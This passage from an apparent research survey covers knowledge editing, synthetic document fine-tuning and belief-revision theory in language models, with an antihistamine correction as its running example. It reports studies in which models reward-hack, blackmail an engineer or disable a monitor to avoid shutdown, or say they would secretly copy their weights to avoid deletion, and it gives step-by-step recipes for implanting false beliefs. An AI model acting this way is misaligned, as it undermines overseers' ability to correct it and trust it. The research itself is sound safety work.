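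Older methods failed in different ways. After 100 edits to Llama 2 7B on a mixture of the three subjects, ROME, MEND and LoRA scored below 15% on a measure of word overlap with the right answers. With GRACE, the model stated the edited rule 94.0% of the time but applied it to particular cases only 2.2% of the time, so the edit had stored little more than the sentence itself. Editing each case separately also works badly. As ROME made more of these edits, its success rate fell from 93.3% to 6.4%, and the model's accuracy on a reasoning test fell from 97.7% to zero.

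Zhou and colleagues propose a method that doesn't change the model's weights. One added network compresses each new rule into a short list of numbers. When a question arrives, a second network blends the relevant rules into a prefix that the model processes along with the question. The training data pairs rules with their instances so that the networks can learn how a rule applies to a case. They report a 28.1% improvement over the best earlier method in applying rules to cases.

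RuleEdit's three measures cover the rule, rewordings of it and its instances. They don't test exceptions, so a method that applied every rule to every member of its class would get a perfect score. This scoring suits a law that sets a fixed penalty, but not a generalisation about drugs that has exceptions.

In *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) edited 200 rules from mathematics and physics. Each rule appears in the benchmark as a formula, a description in words and a worked example. For example, an edit might change the geometric mean from the square root of *a* × *b* to the square root of *a* + *b*, so that the "geometric mean" of 16 and 9 in the worked example is 5.

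Causal tracing suggested that formulas and descriptions depend mainly on early layers of the model, while worked examples depend mainly on middle layers. The new method, DMLE, therefore edits both groups of layers. The table compares the scores of DMLE and MEMIT on Qwen2 7B, in percent.

| Edit | Rule applied correctly to numbers | Rule consistent across all three forms |
|---|---|---|
| MEMIT, one form at a time | 39.9 | 19.6 |
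| All three forms, in the same layers | 50.6 | 82.5 |
| All three forms, in different layers (DMLE) | 64.6 | 87.6 |

Supplying all three forms produced most of the gain in consistency, while the choice of layers helped more with applying the rule to numbers. For the antihistamine correction, this suggests editing in the general statement and several specific cases, such as a patient who takes a tablet and stays alert. DMLE did worse on Llama 3 8B, scoring 41.2% and 45.9% on the two measures. Locality was also poor, at 34 to 52% across the four models tested.

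These mathematical rules have no exceptions either. A default should hold for some members of a category but not others, and the general statement alone doesn't show which.

### How far should an exception reach?

*DeFAb* (Cooper, Sadhu and Velasquez, 2026) studies this problem in explicit sets of rules, without editing any model's weights. Suppose a theory predicts that birds fly, and someone observes a penguin that doesn't. The exception should cover all penguins, because an exception for that one penguin would leave the theory wrong about the next, and an exception for all birds would lose correct predictions about birds that do fly.

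Their existing test doesn't require this. It has 336 tasks, some of which ask the model to repair a theory with an exception, and a simple program solves all of them. An exception that names only the observed individual can pass. Cooper and colleagues are therefore developing a stricter version. If E is the set of the theory's predictions and W is the set that should go, a repair must satisfy

*E(before) \ E(after) = W*,

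which means that the predictions lost are exactly those in W. For penguins, W would contain the prediction that each penguin flies and nothing else.

The antihistamine correction reverses this. The general default changes, while exceptions such as diphenhydramine still cause drowsiness. The same condition works if W contains the prediction of drowsiness for each typical antihistamine. But the condition covers only the withdrawal of those predictions, so a tester must also check that the model now predicts that these drugs leave people alert.

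### A test for the antihistamine correction

An invented drug, introduced in the question as a new antihistamine, is a better typical member to test than loratadine. The model probably learned in training that loratadine is non-drowsy, so it may give the right answer before any edit. It can only answer about the invented drug from what it believes about the class. The invented name shouldn't resemble a real drug's, since word endings can be a clue to what a drug does.

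To test known exceptions, the tester should instead use drugs that the model already describes accurately, and check before the edit whether its belief that they cause drowsiness has support apart from the generalisation about antihistamines. One way is to ask the model whether diphenhydramine would still make people sleepy if antihistamines typically didn't.

| What to test | Example | Right answer after the edit | Closest existing test |
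|---|---|---|---|
| Typical members | Does zorbimel, a new antihistamine, cause drowsiness? | Probably not | RuleEdit's drug classes |
| Known exceptions | Does diphenhydramine cause drowsiness? | Yes, if the model had separate grounds | DeReLab and DeFAb, with no edit to the model |
| Irrelevant qualifications | Does an antihistamine bought on a Tuesday cause drowsiness? | Probably not | DeReLab and Kirkpatrick and Sterken, with no edit |
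| Other properties of the class | Do antihistamines relieve hay fever? | Yes | RippleEdits, for facts about single subjects |
| Other classes with the same property | Do sedatives cause drowsiness? | Yes | Hakimi and colleagues' check on shared tokens |
| Membership | Is diphenhydramine an antihistamine? | Yes | ConceptEdit, which rewards a change |

The qualifications should include some that matter to rational monotony, such as "in tablet form", provided the model doesn't think antihistamine tablets are unusual.

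None of these benchmarks changes a default in a model and then checks whether known exceptions survive, or whether the new default still holds under irrelevant qualifications. They also don't test other classes that share the corrected property. *Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models* (2024) studied how models pass properties from a class to its members, and suggested measuring how knowledge edits affect the internal representations involved.

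An average over the six groups would be a poor score. An edit that did nothing would fail on typical members and irrelevant qualifications but pass the other four groups. An edit that made the model deny that any drug causes drowsiness would fail on diphenhydramine and sedatives but also pass the other four. DeFAb's rule is better because a repair passes only if it changes everything it should and nothing else.

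## How far does fine-tuning on one belief spread, and what limits it?

The edits in the last section used short statements, such as a new definition or formula. Correcting a default also requires reasons and exceptions, which longer texts can include. Synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF) trains a model on thousands of generated documents written as if a claim were true. The model often keeps the resulting belief when questioned, but the training can also change how it treats subjects that the documents never mention.

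### Training on documents that take a claim for granted

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, used SDF to implant 24 false claims in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Write a description, several paragraphs long, of a world where the claim is true, including background, supporting reasons and consequences.
2. Have a language model list the kinds of document that might exist in that world, such as textbooks and news articles. It then thinks of ideas for each kind, writes the documents and revises them once.
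3. Put the same short tag at the start of every document, and add an equal number of ordinary web pages.
4. Fine-tune the model to predict all this text, as in pre-training, but leave the tag out of the loss.

A standard run used 40,000 synthetic documents of about 500 tokens each and a rank-64 LoRA adapter. Generating the documents for one claim cost about $80 with Claude Haiku 3.5, or $16 with GPT-4.1 Nano.

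The description in step 1 settles questions that a one-sentence edit leaves open, such as whether a year would still last as long if gravity weakened with the cube of distance. For antihistamines, the description could explain why people used to think the drugs cause drowsiness and add that diphenhydramine still does.

Slocum and colleagues also tested which features of the documents mattered. Consistency with the description and direct statements of the claim helped much more than realism. Crediting the claim to well-known institutions made no difference. Making the documents more varied hardly affected answers to direct questions, but it greatly improved answers to indirect ones. A developer who trained a model on 40,000 paraphrases of "antihistamines typically do not cause drowsiness" might therefore get a model that repeats the sentence but still tells people not to drive after taking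 antihistamines.

### How deep the belief goes

Slocum and colleagues measured what they call belief depth to find out whether a model had really adopted a claim. One of their claims was that cakes bake best at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. They tested whether the model used the claim in practical tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven, and in rough estimates, such as a bakery's maintenance budget. They also tested whether it kept the claim under pressure. In one test, they told the model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from first principles. In another, a second model argued against the claim for four turns. They also used probes to check whether the model's internal activity represented the claim as true.

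The researchers compared SDF with two alternatives. One was a system prompt (an instruction placed before the conversation), chosen as the most convincing of 20 versions. The other was AlphaEdit, for which they wrote the description as one-sentence edits.

The prompted model used the claims in tasks and estimates but often dropped them when challenged. AlphaEdit did badly on nearly every test, often implanting only part of the story. It was designed for short facts, so the long descriptions put it at a disadvantage, but so would a default with reasons and exceptions. For most claims, SDF did well at getting the model to use the claim and to keep it under pressure, and up to 1,200 tokens of extra reasoning did not consistently weaken the beliefs.

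A model could pass some of these tests by pretending to hold the belief. In a small replication posted on an online forum, a system prompt instructed Llama 3.3 70B to pretend that a false claim about honey was true. The model scored 100% on four simpler measures of belief, and close to that when further instructions challenged the claim. Slocum and colleagues found that a similar prompt did well on direct questions but poorly when they told the model to scrutinise its reasoning. The results differ on how easily a challenge exposes pretence, but both show that direct questions can't detect it.

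An ordinary truth probe mostly classified the SDF claims as true and the facts they replaced as false. Slocum and colleagues then implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in a smaller model and trained probes specifically to tell them apart. These probes identified most of the false claims but missed the most plausible ones, which concerned recent events. The model may still believe the claims they identified. The synthetic documents used words like "surprising" more often than ordinary web pages do, and the probes may have detected that difference instead.

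### Claims that contradict basic knowledge

Synthetic document fine-tuning was least reliable for claims that contradict basic knowledge, such as the claim that gravity follows an inverse-cube law. A model trained on this claim used it to solve physics problems, but called it false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

This is probably because such a claim conflicts with many of the model's other beliefs. The documents teach the new law without removing everything the model had learned about orbits and tides, so a request to look for errors can bring the old knowledge back. In terms of the AGM postulates, the model satisfies Success but not Consistency. More documents helped with these claims. For one of them, the rate of belief was 80% after training once on 40,000 different documents, but 50% after training repeatedly on 2,000.

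Slocum and colleagues measured the probability the unedited model gave to the false answer on multiple-choice questions, and this explained around 60% of the variation in most measures of how well the belief was implanted. A developer could take the same measurement for the antihistamine correction before paying for any documents. The correction should be easier to implant than a new law of gravity, since the model can probably already name some non-drowsy antihistamines.

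### A deep belief that didn't affect later learning

A belief can pass these tests and still not do everything a genuine one would. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) tested how an implanted belief affects what a model learns next. Their roughly 56,000 training documents presented reward hacking (exploiting flaws in a test to get a high score without doing the task) as an acceptable way to help developers find weaknesses. After training, Llama 3.3 70B defended this view in debates and under hostile prompts.

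Jose and Stastny then used reinforcement learning to train the model on 103 coding problems with flawed tests, so that it learned to cheat. Models that learn to cheat this way often start misbehaving elsewhere too. Misalignment scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, were higher in runs with the documents (0.37 to 0.55) than in runs without them (0.25 to 0.36). The documents should have lowered the scores, because a model that thought cheating was acceptable would have no reason to see itself as bad for doing it. Saying in the training prompt that cheating was acceptable did prevent the wider misbehaviour.

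In another test, the documents linked reward hacking to particular ethical views, and models that later learned to cheat adopted those views. Jose and Stastny conclude that SDF can add a new association but has trouble overriding an old one. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) provide more evidence that it can add new associations. They trained two models on documents about different sets of values, then gave both the same further fine-tuning, and the models ended up with different values.

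The antihistamine correction overrides an old association, which is a reason for concern. However, the association in Jose and Stastny's experiment linked a behaviour to a type of character, and a belief about a drug's side effects may be easier to replace. Developers should repeat the tests for the correction after any further training.

### When invented things start to seem real

SDF can also damage beliefs unrelated to the claim. In *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about AI systems with unusual habits, such as bringing up animal welfare. As intended, the models came to believe that invented organisations mentioned in the documents were real. But the models also became more likely to believe in other invented things, which Nutter and colleagues call reality drift.

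The test used prompts such as "Is Harry Potter real or fictional? It is" and compared the probabilities of the two possible endings. The probability that Qwen3 14B assigned to Harry Potter being real rose from 1% before training to 55% afterwards. For the Tyrell Corporation from *Blade Runner*, it rose from 3% to 53%. The test also included made-up names that appear in no known story, including a drug called tavoxidine. A model that gives advice about medicines should not become more likely to treat nonexistent drugs as real.

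Nutter and colleagues ran a similar test with five false factual claims, which are closer to the antihistamine correction. The next table gives average scores for Qwen3 14B. General ability combines scores on exams, instruction-following and software tool use. The model also estimates the probability that various things are real, and the reality gap is its average estimate for real things minus its average for made-up ones. Decisiveness measures how consistently the model prefers one item in a pair to the other, where 0 means it chooses at random.

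| Model | Belief in the false claims | General ability | Reality gap | Decisiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 9.8 | 78.9 | 87.3 | 65.3 |
| After SDF | 92.8 | 63.6 | 67.4 | 30.6 |
| After SDF, stopped earlier | 84.2 | 66.3 | 60.3 | 33.1 |

Stopping training early didn't solve the problem. The reality gap was even smaller at that point, and most of the eventual loss in general ability and decisiveness had already happened.

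A small forum experiment suggests that training on false claims may also weaken a model's distinction between true and false statements. Its author trained two Llama 3 models on three sets of documents, each containing an obvious falsehood, and applied a truth probe to 40 simple statements. In the larger model, the gap between the probe's average scores for true and false statements fell from 0.88 to between 0.67 and 0.78. Training on airline dialogues left the gap unchanged, but training on mathematics reduced it to 0.75, so a change of subject might explain much of the effect. Nutter and colleagues' results are stronger evidence because they cover several models, including one with 284 billion parameters, and far more test items.

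### Traces in unrelated text

Narrow fine-tuning also biases a model towards the subject it was trained on. Slocum and colleagues implanted a false claim about Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS, by training a model only on synthetic documents. The model then sometimes mentioned Relyvrio when asked about choosing a career in healthcare policy.

Narrow fine-tuning biases a model's hidden states toward the training subject even when the model processes unrelated text. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) compared 33 narrowly fine-tuned models with their originals on ordinary web pages, averaging the difference in hidden states over the first five tokens. Adding this difference to the fine-tuned model's hidden states as it generated text made the output resemble the training data. An AI agent with access to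 these results identified the general subject of the training for 91% of the models. An agent that could only question the models, up to 50 times each, identified it for 39%.

Minder and colleagues think the bias is a form of overfitting. When every training document has the same subject, a constant bias towards that subject always lowers the loss. They tested this by removing the bias from the hidden states of three models. All three became worse at predicting the training documents, and two became better at predicting ordinary text. Fine-tuning on varied conversations left little or no trace, which suggests that narrow data causes the bias.

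### A claim about the model's own moral status

An experiment posted on a forum shows how unevenly a belief can spread. Its author trained Qwen3 32B on about 6,900 documents set in an imagined 2027, in which a research consortium has concluded that certain advanced language models are moral persons. The belief scored highly on the tests of how deeply it was held. An automated auditor then talked with the model in seven scenarios.

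In an interview about AI welfare, the model called itself a moral person and said it would secretly copy its weights to avoid deletion. In five workplace scenarios on topics such as shutdown and unpaid AI work, it behaved much like the original model. Broken tool use made the remaining scenario hard to interpret. The experiment covers only one claim and one model, with about five conversations per scenario, so the pattern may not hold elsewhere.

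Still, the belief seems to have spread too little in some ways and too far in others. It had little effect on practical decisions where it was arguably relevant, yet the model applied it to itself, even though the consortium's finding covered only 11 other models. In the antihistamine example, this would be like a model still telling people not to drive after taking one, but also saying that sedatives leave people alert.

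### Broad misbehaviour from narrow examples

The most serious kind of spread affects general conduct, as in the insecure-code example from the first section. Jan Betley and colleagues reported that effect in 2025 and called it emergent misalignment. Nutter and colleagues reproduced it in Qwen3 14B by fine-tuning the model on conversations containing bad medical advice. The model then gave misaligned answers to eight harmless questions 15.0% of the time, compared with 17.0% when the conversations contained risky financial advice. Jose and Stastny reproduced the version that starts with reward hacking.

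The medical result is relevant to the concern in the first section that a correction could make the model careless about safety. An answer telling someone they can take an antihistamine and drive looks like bad medical advice to a model that believes antihistamines cause drowsiness. Nutter and colleagues used only harmful data, so their figures don't predict the effect of an accurate correction. But the figures are a good reason to explain why the advice has changed and to keep the usual warnings about other drugs.

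Researchers still disagree about why training on one task can cause broad misalignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes three kinds of explanation: training may strengthen a harmful character the model already has, the model may respond to the intent implied by the examples, or the training process itself may favour broad changes. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) cites work that supports the third explanation by arguing that broad misalignment is easier to induce than misalignment on one task alone.

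The effect also varies from question to question. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) could predict how well aligned a fine-tuned model's answers would be from the original model's internal activity on the same questions. Before training begins, a developer might use such predictions to decide where to look for damage.

*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* points to evidence that the percentages change substantially when a different judge scores the same answers, and that they don't separate misalignment from a general loss of ability. Some of the strange answers may come from a model that has become less coherent. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) tests for this by asking narrowly fine-tuned models the same questions repeatedly. It reports the effective number of positions a model takes, e^H, where H is the entropy of its answers. A model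 that always takes the same position scores 1, one that splits evenly between two scores 2, and a 90–10 split scores about 1.4. Narrow fine-tuning made the models contradict themselves more, so an answer that looks like a new belief may be only one of several the model would give.

### When training spreads too little

Training meant to improve a model's conduct often has the opposite problem. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to stop Claude models from taking harmful actions in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. They first trained on about 10,000 examples of the assistant behaving well in situations closely resembling the test, which lowered the rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. Adding the assistant's ethical reasons to the examples lowered the rate to about 3%, and using nearly three times as much data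 lowered it to about 1%.

However, training on cases like those in the test did not reduce misbehaviour in separate audits. Kutasov and colleagues got better results by training a model on conversations in which a user faced a dilemma and the assistant gave thoughtful advice. On the original test, 3 million tokens of this data worked as well as 85 million tokens of the test-like examples, and the model also did better in a broader audit.

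Lindsey (2026), of Anthropic, writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. But some fixes do generalise. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents search for ways to fix ten specific faults, such as deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in long conversations and on larger models, and largely preserved general ability. The agents judged each attempt on several safety benchmarks at once, which may have favoured methods that generalise.

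Fine-tuning can spread too far or not far enough for the same reason. Training makes a model more likely to produce whatever its examples have in common, which may not match what logically follows from them. A model trained only on documents about antihistamines may learn to bring up antihistamines, while one trained only on examples of the assistant turning down one kind of temptation may learn little about other kinds. Kutasov and colleagues' results suggest that including reasons helps. For example, the documents could explain that newer antihistamines barely act on the brain. From that, the model could work out what to expect of a new drug and why an older one like diphenhydramine is different.

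### Mixing in ordinary text

The simplest way to limit the spread is to add unrelated text to the training data. This is called replay when the text comes from the model's original training data or something similar. Minder and colleagues added between 4,000 and 80,000 web pages to 40,000 synthetic documents. Even 4,000 pages greatly reduced the traces that fine-tuning left in the models' hidden states. When there were as many web pages as synthetic documents, AI agents could no longer reliably work out what the training had been about.

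In Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest addition removed the traces but also weakened belief in the implanted claims. Belief weakened less in Qwen3 1.7B and Gemma 3 1B. An equal mixture also doubles the number of documents to train on. Slocum and colleagues used an equal mixture for their main results on Llama 3.3 70B and found little loss of belief.

*An Investigation of Model Coherence* found that mixing harmless data into politically slanted training answers about economics brought the models' consistency back to normal. Changing the tone of the answers had no clear effect. In other models, adding more reasoning to the training answers did not fully restore consistency.

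Mixing in ordinary text doesn't remove every side effect. Jose and Stastny's documents made their model more willing to use blackmail to stop a monitoring system, even before it learned to cheat, and changing the proportion of ordinary text didn't reduce this. Ordinary text probably helps more with damage from repetition than with damage from what the documents imply. It also does little to protect the sedative default directly, because few web pages mention sedatives.

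### Tags and penalties on change

The tag at the start of each synthetic document works differently. During training, antihistamine documents appear only after the tag, so the model can learn to write them when the tag is present and not otherwise. Training leaves the tag itself out of the loss, so the model doesn't learn to produce it. Slocum and colleagues found that adding a tag to an equal mixture further reduced irrelevant mentions, with little effect on belief.

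In Nutter and colleagues' experiments on Qwen3 14B, tags roughly halved the probability the model gave to invented things being real. For made-up names, it fell from 58.8% to 27.7%. But tags also weakened the habits the documents were meant to teach, by 12.8 points out of 100. A tag may therefore make it harder for a correction to reach every relevant conversation.

Another approach penalises the model for changing its predictions on ordinary text. The loss becomes

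*L = L(documents) + β × KL(ordinary text)*,

where β sets the strength of the penalty. KLOD applies a similar penalty to the sentences that contain the correction. Slocum and colleagues tried the version for ordinary text on a small Qwen3 model. It reduced irrelevant mentions with only a slight loss of belief, but β had to be between 100 and 1,000, and the tag worked better. They didn't test whether the penalty protected neighbouring beliefs. It can protect only what the sample of text covers, as with the null-space methods.

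### Training an earlier version of the model

Nutter and colleagues suspect that much of the damage occurs because SDF interferes with post-training. They therefore train a LoRA adapter on the model as it was before post-training, then add the resulting change to the finished model:

*new weights = finished weights + change learned on the earlier version*.

They call this grafting. With the five false claims, it gave a belief score of 81.8, general ability of 78.1, a reality gap of 80.5 and decisiveness of 60.1. Compared with the earlier stopping point in the table above, the beliefs were almost as strong and the damage was much smaller.

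Grafting can also weaken what the documents teach. In the experiments on unusual habits, Llama 3.3 70B displayed the habits much less after grafting, scoring 42.5 compared with 74.6 after ordinary SDF. The earlier version must also come from before any post-training. When Nutter and colleagues took adapters from later stages of another model, OLMo 3 32B, most of the protection disappeared.

Grafting also seemed to reduce emergent misalignment, but probably by weakening the effect of the conversational training data without making it any safer. After training on bad medical advice, the model gave misaligned answers only 0.13% of the time. When Nutter and colleagues tripled the strength of the added change, the rate rose to 15.8%.

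### The model's own answers

Developers can also train a model on answers it wrote itself. The model was already likely to produce these answers, so training on them should disturb it less than training on someone else's text. But they may contain too little of the change the developers want.

Kutasov and colleagues' results show this drawback. Training on the model's own good answers lowered misbehaviour only to 15%. For the advice conversations, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how it should behave. Misbehaviour ended at about 1% with this step and 19% without it. The experiments didn't measure how much the training disturbed other beliefs, so they don't test the expected benefit of using the model's own answers.

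A developer could train the model on both rewritten answers for the correction and its own earlier answers for beliefs that should stay the same. The training data would then include the model's old answer about sedatives and drowsiness. Training on the old answers would also reinforce any mistakes in them, so someone would need to check them first.

### Examples that mark the boundary

Boundary examples show the model where a correction stops applying. For the antihistamine default, they might describe a patient who becomes sleepy after taking diphenhydramine or a sedative. Unlike ordinary web pages, they cover the beliefs the correction is most likely to disturb.

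The closest evidence comes from Nutter and colleagues' experiments on unusual habits. After documents had taught a model its habit, a second stage trained it on conversations in which the model did not readily show the habit in unrelated contexts or under pressure. This stage partly repaired the reality drift in Qwen3 14B. A truth probe's score for separating real things from fictional ones, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect, had fallen from 84 to 65 after the documents and recovered to 75. After ordinary SDF, the second stage increased the total loss in general ability from 5.9 to 9.1 points in Qwen3 but reduced it from 6.1 to 3.6 in Llama 3.3 70B.

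That stage was meant to hide a habit, and it didn't include exceptions to a generalisation. The model that took itself for a moral person is another reason to include such exceptions, because it applied the finding to itself despite a list of the 11 models that the finding covered. Documents that name the drugs covered by the new default might fail in the same way unless other documents describe drugs that it doesn't cover.

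A developer should test the model on cases that the boundary examples don't cover. Kutasov and colleagues' first examples improved results on cases like those in training but not on the separate audits. If a developer trains the model on statements that diphenhydramine and common sedatives cause drowsiness, correct answers about those drugs show only that the model learned those statements, so the test should use other sedating drugs.

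## Do language models satisfy the postulates?

This question can mean whether a model revises its beliefs rationally when a prompt contains new information, or whether changing a model's weights amounts to a rational revision. A model could do well on the first and badly on the second. When the information is in the prompt, the model can compare it with what it has already learned and reason about any conflict. During training, a program adjusts the weights to make certain text more likely, and nobody works out what else should change. Hase and colleagues include the second question among their open problems, because there is no obvious reason why a little training on questions and answers should trigger whatever process of belief revision a model has learned.

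### New information in a prompt

*AGM-Bench* (2026) addresses the first question with 2,400 artificial reasoning problems, in which models receive new information that may contradict what they already accept. All seven models usually accepted the new information (Success) and avoided contradictions (Consistency). But they systematically violated Preservation, which requires unrelated beliefs to stay the same, and Inclusion, which rules out conclusions that neither the old beliefs nor the new information supports.

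The good result on Success isn't surprising, since a model can satisfy it by repeating a sentence from the prompt. Preservation, in the benchmark's sense, doesn't follow from the eight AGM postulates, because full-meet revision satisfies all eight and can still violate it. It is closer to Parikh's relevance axiom, so the models failed a test that is stricter than AGM but matters more for corrections.

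The models did worse when they had to revise several times. They held on to retracted information and gave up beliefs that the new evidence didn't affect. Two models trained to reason at length, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, did better than ordinary chat models on single revisions but deteriorated faster over a series. Both date from early 2025, and newer models may do better. GPT-5.1 almost always ignored irrelevant updates in the DeReLab conversations, but those updates contradicted nothing, which made them easier to handle than retractions.

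### Withdrawing a reason

After a retraction, a model should stop believing the retracted claim without starting to believe its opposite. Belief revision theorists call this contraction. *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* (Park, Lim and Choi, 2026) studies contraction in ten open-weight models with 4 to 32 billion parameters.

In their simplest task, the model must choose the candidate who has priority or, if nobody does, the one with the highest score. Suppose A scores 7, B scores 9 and C scores 5, and B has priority. The model picks B. If the user then withdraws the statement that B has priority, B is still the right choice because B has the highest score. In other cases, the candidate with priority doesn't have the highest score, so the answer should change after the withdrawal.

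The table gives the ten models' average accuracy, in percent, on this task and three others. bAbI involves keeping track of events in a story, while FOLIO and ProofWriter involve logical inference.

| Task | Before the retraction | Answer should stay | Answer should stay, with brief reasoning | Answer should change | Answer should change, with brief reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a candidate | 100.0 | 46.7 | 74.5 | 93.1 | 91.8 |
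| bAbI | 76.1 | 64.5 | 79.8 | 56.4 | 80.1 |
| FOLIO | 63.1 | 30.9 | 53.5 | 81.3 | 80.9 |
| ProofWriter | 52.7 | 28.6 | 41.2 | 42.3 | 58.4 |

Except on bAbI, the models were much better at changing an answer than at keeping one that they still had grounds for. This may be because they sometimes treated the loss of a reason for a candidate as a reason against it. In some of their written reasoning, after one candidate lost priority, the model excluded it altogether and chose between the other two.

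Telling the models to review the remaining evidence helped only a little. Across five models, it raised accuracy by an average of 3.2 percentage points in cases where the answer should stay the same, compared with 1.4 points for a general request to be accurate. Larger models weren't always more accurate. On the candidate task, Qwen3 14B kept the right answer 17.1% of the time, compared with 29.2% for Qwen3 4B and 91.1% for Llama 3.1 8B.

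Fine-tuning had a much larger effect. Park and colleagues trained a separate LoRA adapter on each task for the same five models. In cases where the answer should stay the same, accuracy on the task used for training rose by 31.5 to 53.2 points. But when they tested the candidate-task adapters on the other three tasks, the average gains were only 2.0 to 6.0 points. Results also varied widely between models. On FOLIO, Gemma 3 4B gained 23.4 points and Llama 3.1 8B lost 10.8. The models seem to have learned mostly how to do the particular task they were trained on. An adapter can master the candidate task by learning to compare scores after every retraction, which doesn't help with a logic problem.

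The AGM postulates for contraction would allow the models' mistake. Full-meet contraction, the counterpart of full-meet revision, keeps only the old beliefs that also follow from the negation of the retracted statement. An agent that used it to give up "B has priority" would also forget B's score. Park and colleagues apply a stricter standard, in which the retracted statement is deleted from the list of premises and the consequences are worked out again. This resembles replacing a default on a list, the method that did best in the comparison with lexicographic revision. The standard can be applied to a prompt because a prompt, unlike the weights, contains a list of premises.

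If the model has separate grounds for its belief about diphenhydramine, that belief has the same structure as B's candidacy, because those grounds remain when a user withdraws the general claim about antihistamines. A model that answers without reasoning might drop the belief anyway, so a tester who gives the correction in a prompt should check for this.

### Describing a training step as a revision

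Aravanis (2025), in *Machine Learning as Iterated Belief Change à la Darwiche and Pearl*, takes up the second question for networks whose inputs are all 0 or 1 and whose output is converted to 0 or 1 by a threshold. Each possible combination of input values counts as a world. The belief set K contains every sentence that is true in all the worlds for which the network outputs 1. If a training step changes some of the outputs, it replaces one belief set, K₁, with another, K₂.

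In earlier work, Aravanis proved that for every such step there are two sentences, φ and ψ, such that

*K₂ = (K₁ ∗ φ) ÷ ψ*,

where ∗ is full-meet revision and ÷ is full-meet contraction. The step is therefore equivalent to a revision followed by a contraction. Because full-meet methods behave so badly, the 2025 paper proves a second version. It uses lexicographic revision and a similar method called moderate contraction, which moves the worlds where ψ is false ahead of the worlds where it is true, apart from those the agent still regards as most plausible. The same two methods describe the whole of training, and both satisfy the Darwiche–Pearl postulates or their counterparts for contraction.

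The second theorem requires the network's answer to each input to change at most once during training, a condition Aravanis states in terms of distances between belief sets. One network that met it learned to answer 1 when at least two of its three inputs are 1. It began by answering 1 to all eight possible inputs and corrected its four mistakes in three stages, never changing an answer back. Aravanis reports that the condition also held for a network that learned to tell handwritten 0s from 1s using 30 small images, but each image has 100 pixels, and the 2¹⁰⁰ possible inputs are too many to check. Aravanis presents the condition as a common pattern that training doesn't guarantee.

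### Choosing the sentences afterwards

The theorems may seem to show that training is a form of rational revision, but this depends on where φ and ψ come from. The proof constructs them from the network's answers before and after the step:

1. If the network answers 1 to some inputs both before and after, φ is a sentence true of exactly those inputs. Revising by φ removes the inputs whose answer changed from 1 to 0.
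2. ψ is then a sentence false of exactly the inputs whose answer changed from 0 to 1. Contracting by ψ lets those inputs in.
3. If the two sets of inputs have nothing in common, φ describes the new set and ψ is a logical truth, so the contraction does nothing.

Consider a small network that predicts drowsiness from two inputs, whether someone took an antihistamine and whether they took a sedative. A developer trains it on one example, in which a person took only an antihistamine and stayed alert. The table shows two possible results.

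| Input | Before | Careful step | Careless step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antihistamine only | drowsy | alert | alert |
| Sedative only | drowsy | drowsy | alert |
| Both | drowsy | drowsy | drowsy |
| Neither | alert | alert | alert |
| φ, chosen afterwards | | "They took a sedative" | "They took both drugs" |

The careless step makes the prediction for sedatives wrong, but both steps still count as revisions, because the proof uses a stronger sentence for the careless one. Both theorems apply, since the answer to an input can't change more than once in a single step.

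If we fix the sentence in advance, the postulates distinguish the careful step from the careless one. The training example rules out "drowsy" for people who took only an antihistamine, so the natural sentence is "they did not take an antihistamine alone". This sentence is consistent with K₁, so Inclusion and Vacuity together determine the result, which is the careful step. The careless step violates Inclusion because it also rules out an input that the example didn't concern.

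The construction never uses the weights, the loss or the training example. If someone replaced the network's weights with random numbers, the first theorem would supply sentences for that change too. The plausibility ordering doesn't come from the network either, since the second proof begins by treating all the worlds outside the first belief set as equally plausible. Aravanis's results show that the terms of belief revision can describe training, but not that training on a statement revises the network's beliefs by that statement, which is what a developer needs to know. Aravanis argues that the two sentences reflect information from the training labels, and leaves the exact relationship for further study.

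### Postulates for classifiers

A network's accepted inputs also may not be equivalent to worlds. Schwind, Inoue and Marquis (2023), in *Editing Boolean Classifiers*, point out that an agent's worlds are rival possibilities, only one of which is real, whereas many of the inputs a classifier accepts can belong to the same class. Suppose a classifier's list of drugs that cause drowsiness contains diphenhydramine and a sedative, and it then receives two correct examples, diphenhydramine and chlorphenamine. Revision would keep only diphenhydramine, the drug the two sets share, so the classifier would drop the sedative and fail to add chlorphenamine.

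They propose four postulates for adding examples to a class:

- The edited classifier accepts all the new examples.
- If it already accepted them, nothing changes.
- The way someone writes down the classifier or the examples makes no difference.
- If the edited classifier also accepts some further cases, including those cases among the examples would have given the same result.

Consistency has no counterpart, because a class can be empty without contradiction. As with AGM, the postulates allow some very poor methods. One accepts everything once it is given an example it had rejected. Another discards the old class and accepts only the new examples, much like full-meet revision. A third only adds the new examples to the old class, so it loses nothing but doesn't generalise. Schwind and colleagues offer methods between these extremes, such as one that also accepts the cases between a new example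 and the most similar cases already in the class.

Fine-tuning with ordinary cross-entropy fails the second of these postulates, so even an unnecessary correction can disturb other beliefs. KLOD satisfies it when the original model already gives the target a probability above the threshold, because every term in the loss is then at its minimum and the weights don't change.

*On Belief Change for Multi-Label Classifier Encodings* (2021) also finds standard belief change unsuitable for classifiers. It introduces a new operation, rectification, to make a classifier comply with known rules while changing it as little as possible.

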